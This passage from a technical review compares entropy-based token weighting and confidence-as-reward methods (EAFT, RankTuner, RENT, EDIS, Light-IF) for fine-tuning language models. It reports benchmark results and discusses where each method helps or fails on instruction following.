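| Low entropy, unlikely target | uses it | low weight | above 1 | uses it | almost full weight |
| High entropy, likely target | usually uses it | high weight | below 1 | uses it | reduced weight |
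| High entropy, unlikely target | uses it | high weight | about 1 | uses it | reduced weight |

Every method in the table except RankTuner can be read as favouring tokens either because their labels are more reliable or because they leave more to learn. A label here is whatever training treats as correct. EGRSD gives more weight to confident tokens because their labels are supposed to be more reliable. ConfPO and TIP favour tokens that leave more to learn. EAFT does too, but it gives less weight to tokens when learning them might overwrite something valuable.

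A simplified calculation shows why both considerations matter. Suppose a label is right with probability $q$, and that learning a wrong label does as much harm as learning a right one does good. The expected benefit of training on the token is then roughly

$$(2q-1)(1-p)$$

The first factor depends on how reliable the label is, and the second on how much the model can still learn from the token. A token with a 99% reliable label and a probability of 0.99 has an expected benefit of about 0.01. With an 80% reliable label and a probability of 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.42. If the label is right only half the time, the expected benefit is zero, however unlikely the token is.

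Trusting confident tokens can therefore help when labels are unreliable, provided that higher confidence goes with more reliable labels. Training on uncertain tokens can help when something other than the model's confidence supports the labels. That support comes from a program that checks final answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the high-entropy fifth of tokens, from the preference labels in ConfPO, and from the teacher in TIP.

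Ke and colleagues' measurements show that favouring reliability alone puts the emphasis on positions where the student has almost nothing left to learn from the teacher. In the tenth of positions where the teacher had the lowest entropy, the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for the student's token differed by only 0.002 nats on average. In the tenth with the highest entropy, the difference was 0.329 nats.

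Favouring uncertain tokens also favours noise. RankTuner's developers measured this by inserting noise into training text and checking how much of it each rule ranked among the most important tenth of tokens. A random ranking would put about 10% of the noise there. Ranking by high entropy put 55% there, ranking by low target probability 40%, and RankTuner, which combines the two signals, 26%.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) excludes high-entropy tokens from fine-tuning, which is almost the reverse of EAFT. It does so because the label at some uncertain positions is acceptable but arbitrary. If "essentially" and "basically" are equally good, training on either one makes the model's output less varied without improving it. The method also excludes tokens where the model has already moved far from its starting point.

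Uncertain tokens can also be excluded from the ordinary fine-tuning loss to preserve variety for later reinforcement learning. After this kind of fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, Qwen3-4B solved 41.7% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 41.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger for problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, at 68.4% compared with 63.3%. Extra loss terms preserve entropy and limit drift at the excluded positions, so the exclusion may not account for all of the improvement. Still, ignoring uncertain tokens and emphasizing them can each beat ordinary fine-tuning, for different goals.

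### Which results concern instructions?

Most of these experiments measure mathematics scores or how few tokens training can use, and neither shows whether a low-entropy token fits an instruction. Diao and colleagues' IFEval results are more relevant:

| Model | Fine-tuned for | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | mathematics | 81.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics | 78.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
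| GLM4-9B | mathematics | 74.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | medicine | 85.0 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | tool use | 81.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

EAFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all five cases, although two of the gaps are under a point. This is modest evidence that low entropy signals a token that fits its instruction. A post-trained model's confident predictions seem to include habits that help it follow instructions, and leaving those predictions alone preserves the habits. But the training data taught mathematics, medicine and tool use, so the experiment shows how to keep an existing ability rather than which tokens satisfy a constraint. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that EAFT would preserve errors the model makes confidently.

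Xu and colleagues found evidence in the other direction on DeepPlanning, a planning benchmark. They scored the student, Qwen3-1.7B, by the percentage of a traveller's personal requirements, such as a budget limit or a dietary restriction, that its plans met.

| Tokens used in training | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| A fifth, by high entropy | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| A fifth, by combined score | 12.1 | 12.6 |
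| A fifth, confident mistakes only | 12.6 | 13.6 |

Training on the confident mistakes worked best with both teachers. Xu and colleagues suggest that a single confident choice, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a plan. The gains are about a point, and even the best student met fewer than one requirement in seven, so the result may not apply to stronger models. It does suggest that many of the tokens that cause a weak student to miss a constraint have low entropy.

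The ConfPO results relate only loosely to instructions, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure general preference, and a gain on them could come from style.

RankTuner's gains outside mathematics may partly reflect the model incidentally learning to answer in the required format. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.5% on ARC's harder questions and 7.9% on GPQA, well below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. Many of its answers were probably in a form the scoring software couldn't use. RankTuner raised the scores to 53.6% and 29.6%, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of better knowledge from that of better formatting.

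An instruction that bans an obvious word would test these methods more directly. Suppose a model gives the forbidden word a probability of 0.86 and the only permitted alternative 0.14, and the training text uses the alternative. The entropy is 0.40 nats, so EAFT would cut that token's weight to 0.13, even though the model needs to learn it. ConfPO would probably keep the token at full weight because 0.14 is low. TIP would keep it only if the teacher was better at obeying the ban.

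## Entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far use entropy to set how much a token counts, and use a label, a teacher or a program to determine whether to make it more or less likely. Some researchers have dropped that outside judgment and reward a model only for being confident. Their approach depends on confidence being a sign of quality.

### RENT rewards low average entropy

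Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, call their method RENT, for reinforcement learning via entropy minimization. The model writes five responses to each question, and the reward for a response is its average next-token entropy with the sign reversed:

$$R(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t$$

Every token counts equally, from the first word of the reasoning to the final answer. The GRPO (group relative policy optimization) algorithm compares the five rewards, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the five responses have average entropies of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 nats, training reinforces the two with the lowest entropy, whether or not their answers are right.

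The entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model picks there, so this reward can only favour tokens that lead to more predictable text later. If every response were one token long, all five would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, they also trained each model with a reward for putting its answer in the required format. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six models:

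| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH-500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so it did more than fix the format. But the format reward alone added 2.8 points on average, about half of RENT's 5.7.

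Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the same questions they were later tested on. They never saw the answers, but the gains might not carry over to new questions. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, Mistral rose from 38.1% to 49.2%, while the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Most of those five had little room to improve, so it's still unclear from GSM8K how well the method generalizes.

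Prabhudesai and colleagues also examined which tokens' entropy best predicted accuracy before training. Entropy in the last part of a response was a much better predictor than entropy in the first part. In their introduction, they describe the final answer's tokens as especially informative, but in their later analysis the entropy of those tokens alone correlated only weakly with accuracy.

The RENT paper presents the fact that confidence and accuracy rise together during training as evidence that they are linked. But RENT raises confidence by design, so the two would rise together if accuracy improved for any reason. GRPO also compares responses to the same question, and Zhou and colleagues found average entropy close to useless for such comparisons in four of their five reasoning models. RENT's models are of a different kind and may have a stronger signal, but the conflicting results are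 a reason to look for other explanations of the gains.

### Different measures of confidence

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two similar rewards. One adds up the token entropies instead of averaging them, which penalizes length. For example, a 200-token response at 0.2 nats per token totals 40 nats, and a 100-token response at 0.3 totals 30. The shorter response therefore gets the higher reward, whereas the longer one would under RENT's average.

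The other reward is the log-probability of the whole response, so it uses surprisal instead of entropy. The two rewards have the same average over everything the model might write, but they can rank individual responses differently because only the log-probability depends directly on which tokens the model produced.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried minimizing entropy directly, without a reward, by adjusting the model to make each distribution more concentrated.

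Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a measure called self-certainty. As Prabhudesai and colleagues explain, both self-certainty and negative entropy measure distance from a uniform distribution $U$, but in opposite directions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,U) = \ln V - H(p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p) = -\ln V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln p_j$$

The first is RENT's reward at one position, apart from a constant. The second is self-certainty, which weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Changing the four probabilities from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 lowers the entropy only from 0.17 to 0.14 nats, but it roughly doubles self-certainty, from 2.08 to 4.10, even though the most likely token's probability is unchanged.

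On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks and Intuitor 55.5%. TTRL, which rewards agreement with the most common answer, averaged 55.9%. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME, where RENT scored 27.0% and TTRL 17.2%, a gap of about three problems.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimizes semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording. Its method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

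Agarwal and colleagues compared their methods with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They trained on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, starting from a different 7B model for each subject. The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Training | Checked answers? | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen-based model, coding | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
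|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 | not tested |
| Summed entropy as reward | no | 42.9 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Log-probability as reward | no | 41.6 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Direct minimization | no | 40.2 | 22.8 | 20.5 |

On Qwen, rewarding low entropy without checking the answers worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On Llama, it produced less than a sixth of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacked some of the reasoning behaviors Qwen had acquired in pretraining, so its confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness.

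They also tested the method on predicting whether a person would agree with a new statement about values, given other statements by the same person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after it. This negative result is useful because a good answer in this task depends on the user, as it does with many instructions.

### How much of the gain comes from confidence?

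Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of which reward confidence. In most of the seven, the models' reported scores before training were well below official or standardized results. Some trained models did worse than the starting model did when evaluated correctly. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could therefore have produced some of the reported gains without any training.

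The version of RENT described here acknowledges advice on evaluation from all three. It still states that the Qwen mathematics models often start at or near zero, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct starts at 95.6% on GSM8K in the paper's own results. That claim is probably left over from an earlier evaluation. A low starting score would also inflate the gains in Agarwal and colleagues' table, but it wouldn't explain why their unlabeled methods matched GRPO, since those methods and GRPO started from the same model.

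Random rewards can also help Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the papers that Chandak and colleagues examined, reports that random rewards added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, while rewards for correct answers added 28.8. Random rewards often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random rewards added only 2.6 points on average, against 7.5 for RENT. The scores with random rewards were within half a point of those with the format reward on each benchmark.

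Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave learning algorithms a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. Unlike a standard algorithm, GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. GRPO may therefore make a model more confident even when the reward contains no information.

Raising entropy has improved scores too. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang examines an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 after training with an entropy term and no reward for right answers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, such training helps at first and then makes the model collapse. Since both raising and lowering entropy can improve Qwen's scores, a gain from entropy minimization doesn't by itself show that confident responses are better.

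### Sharpening a right answer or a wrong one

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains after about ten updates on a single unlabeled example. It used a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on text that excluded the test questions, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gains. Ten updates on one question can't teach a model much mathematics. The training made already likely tokens even more likely, which suggests that it mostly strengthened abilities the model already had.

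Whether sharpening helps depends on which answer leads at the start. Suppose a question has 27 possible answers. Two have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, and the other 25, all wrong, have 0.01 each. On question A the right answer has 0.40, and on question B it has 0.35. To imitate training that concentrates the distribution, raise every probability to the power $k$ and rescale:

$$p_i^{(k)} = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_j p_j^k}$$

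| $k$ | Entropy on both questions, in nats | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 56% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 63% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.57 | 74% | 26% |
| 16 | 0.34 | 89% | 11% |

Entropy falls by the same amount on both questions, so it can't show which one is going wrong. On question B, accuracy rises at first because sharpening removes the 25 rare mistakes, then falls as the most common wrong answer replaces the correct one.

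If 60% of a model's questions are like A and the rest are like B, its accuracy starts at 38% and rises towards 60%. If 30% are like A, accuracy starts at 36.5%, climbs to 47% when $k$ is 2 and eventually falls to 30%. Prolonged sharpening therefore helps the first model and harms the second, even though their accuracy was almost the same before training. In this simplified case, the final accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer was already the most likely.

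Stopping a run at the right time can avoid the decline. Agarwal and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning runs early based on results on a validation set. If that set was labeled, as validation sets usually are, labels still helped determine when training stopped.

Sharpening also makes it harder to recover a right answer by trying again. On question B, eight independent attempts initially have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but only a 59% chance when $k$ is 16. A program that checks answers would have fewer right answers to find.

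Real training can do more than this formula allows. RENT changes which lines of reasoning the model follows, and a better line could lead to an answer that was rare before. Sharpening alone also makes it hard to explain what Agarwal and colleagues found when they lowered entropy during generation, without training. When they lowered the temperature adaptively, Llama averaged 23.1% in mathematics, more than after any of their entropy training. Always taking the most likely token, the extreme form of sharpening, left it at 19.6%. The difference may partly be chance, since some of the test sets are small.

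### How entropy moves during a response

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that averaging discards useful information about when a model becomes uncertain. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score counts two kinds of event. A burst occurs when entropy rises by more than a set threshold over a window of tokens. A rebound occurs when entropy is well above the lowest value so far in the response. The score combines the two counts with the variance of the entropies:

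$$\mathrm{EDIS} = \frac{S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}}}{2}\,\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Var}(H)\bigr)$$

Suppose one ten-token response has an entropy of 0.3 nats at every token, while another alternates between 0 and 0.6, so both average 0.3. With a window of one token and both thresholds at 0.5, the first response scores 0. The second has five bursts and five rebounds and scores about 5.5.

EDIS predicted the correctness of 26,356 mathematics responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. The responses answered different questions and were sampled at different temperatures, so question difficulty could account for some of the signal.

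Zhu and colleagues also used EDIS to choose among responses to the same question, which removes that problem. They kept the eight responses with the lowest EDIS scores out of 128. Average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 40.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

The score may work largely because of simpler features. It adds up events without dividing by length, so a response twice as long with the same pattern scores twice as high. Liu found that length alone predicted correctness better than entropy on GSM8K, and Zhu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include length. The rebound count also depends less on timing than it seems to. Once entropy has been close to zero, which happens early in most mathematical text, every later token above the threshold counts as a rebound. One wrong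 response in Zhu and colleagues' paper also contains stray Thai characters. If text like this is common in the two weaker models' responses, detecting it could explain why those models gained the most.

Unlike RENT's reward, EDIS only sets how much each response counts in training, while a check of the final answer still determines whether the response is good. Stable correct responses and unstable incorrect ones get the most weight. This weighting raised majority-vote accuracy on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 from 62.1% to 66.8%, or by about two problems. Both scores are exaggerated because each is the best from evaluations made every ten steps of a 500-step run.

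Zhu and colleagues tested EDIS only on mathematics. It may not detect broken constraints, because a reply written smoothly in the wrong language could have very few entropy spikes.

### Keeping entropy up to follow instructions

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, trained models on instructions with checkable constraints and took care to stop entropy from falling too far. They had noticed that reasoning models often restated a complex instruction without checking whether their draft met it. In one example, the third word of the fourth sentence must be "light" or "lights". Their trained model drafts "under the neon lights", counts the words and rewrites the sentence because "neon" is third.

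A program provides the reward. For example, a response gets 0.10 for the right number of paragraphs, 0.20 for the right number of sentences and an extra 1.00 for meeting every constraint. Entropy is involved in two other ways.

First, the models learn to plan and check from about 2,000 good examples. In this stage, called Entropy-SFT, each token's score is its surprisal minus 0.8 times the entropy at that position, and the models train only on high-scoring tokens. An unlikely token scores high where the model is confident, because it contains something new. Leaving out high-entropy tokens preserves some of the model's uncertainty for the next stage.

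The second stage is reinforcement learning with an added term, called TEA, that raises entropy. TEA is strongest at tokens where the update would otherwise reduce entropy most, namely already likely tokens in high-reward responses.

The table shows how each part affected a 1.7-billion-parameter model. SuperCLUE is a Chinese test of strict instructions, and IFBench uses types of constraint that weren't in the training data. The scores are percentages.

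| Training | SuperCLUE | IFEval | CFBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-1.7B) | 8.1 | 74.7 | 68 | 28.8 |
| Entropy-SFT only | 6.5 | 83.6 | 71 | 33.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 13.5 | 81.9 | 67 | 32.2 |
| Entropy-SFT, then GRPO | 15.3 | 82.6 | 71 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then TEA | 16.6 | 84.5 | 68 | 33.3 |
| Entropy-SFT, then TEA | 23.1 | 88.3 | 72 | 36.8 |

After Entropy-SFT, ordinary GRPO slightly lowered the IFEval score even though a program rewarded compliance. TEA raised the score by 4.7 points. Two other ways of keeping entropy up also beat ordinary GRPO on IFEval, scoring 84.4% and 86.7%, although the weaker one did slightly worse on IFBench. The full method, with a second round of reinforcement learning on harder prompts, raised Qwen3-32B from 87.7% to 93.8% on IFEval and from 38.4% to 57.5% on IFBench.

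These results count against rewarding low entropy throughout a response, at least when the response includes a long chain of reasoning. They don't show that a flat distribution is desirable at the word that must meet a constraint. Wang, Wen and colleagues want variety in the reasoning so that the model considers alternatives and checks its work. They warn that overly deterministic outputs may still contain errors unrelated to high-entropy tokens.

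They also observed that when a token starts with a low probability and becomes more likely, its entropy rises and then falls. This happened with "check" as the model learned to check its drafts. With only two options, raising a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.50 and then to 0.95 takes the entropy from 0.20 to 0.69 nats and back to 0.20. Direct entropy minimization would therefore work against the first half of that change.

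The same applies to the earlier example of a forbidden word with a probability of 0.86 and a single permitted alternative. The quickest way to lower the entropy is to make the forbidden word even more likely. Shifting probability to the permitted word would first raise the entropy to 0.69 nats, when the two words are equally likely, and only then lower it.

RENT could also entrench a violation in another way. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French, and the model's French replies average 0.5 nats of entropy per token while its English replies average 0.3. Even if four of the five sampled replies are in French, RENT gives the English one the highest reward.

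Neither Prabhudesai and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues report results on a benchmark of checkable constraints such as IFEval. *Light-IF* already has the prompts and checking program needed to get such results. Researchers could train a model on those prompts with negative entropy as the only reward, and run the program at regular intervals without using its results in training. This would show whether compliance rises with confidence, and whether it later falls as it does on question B.
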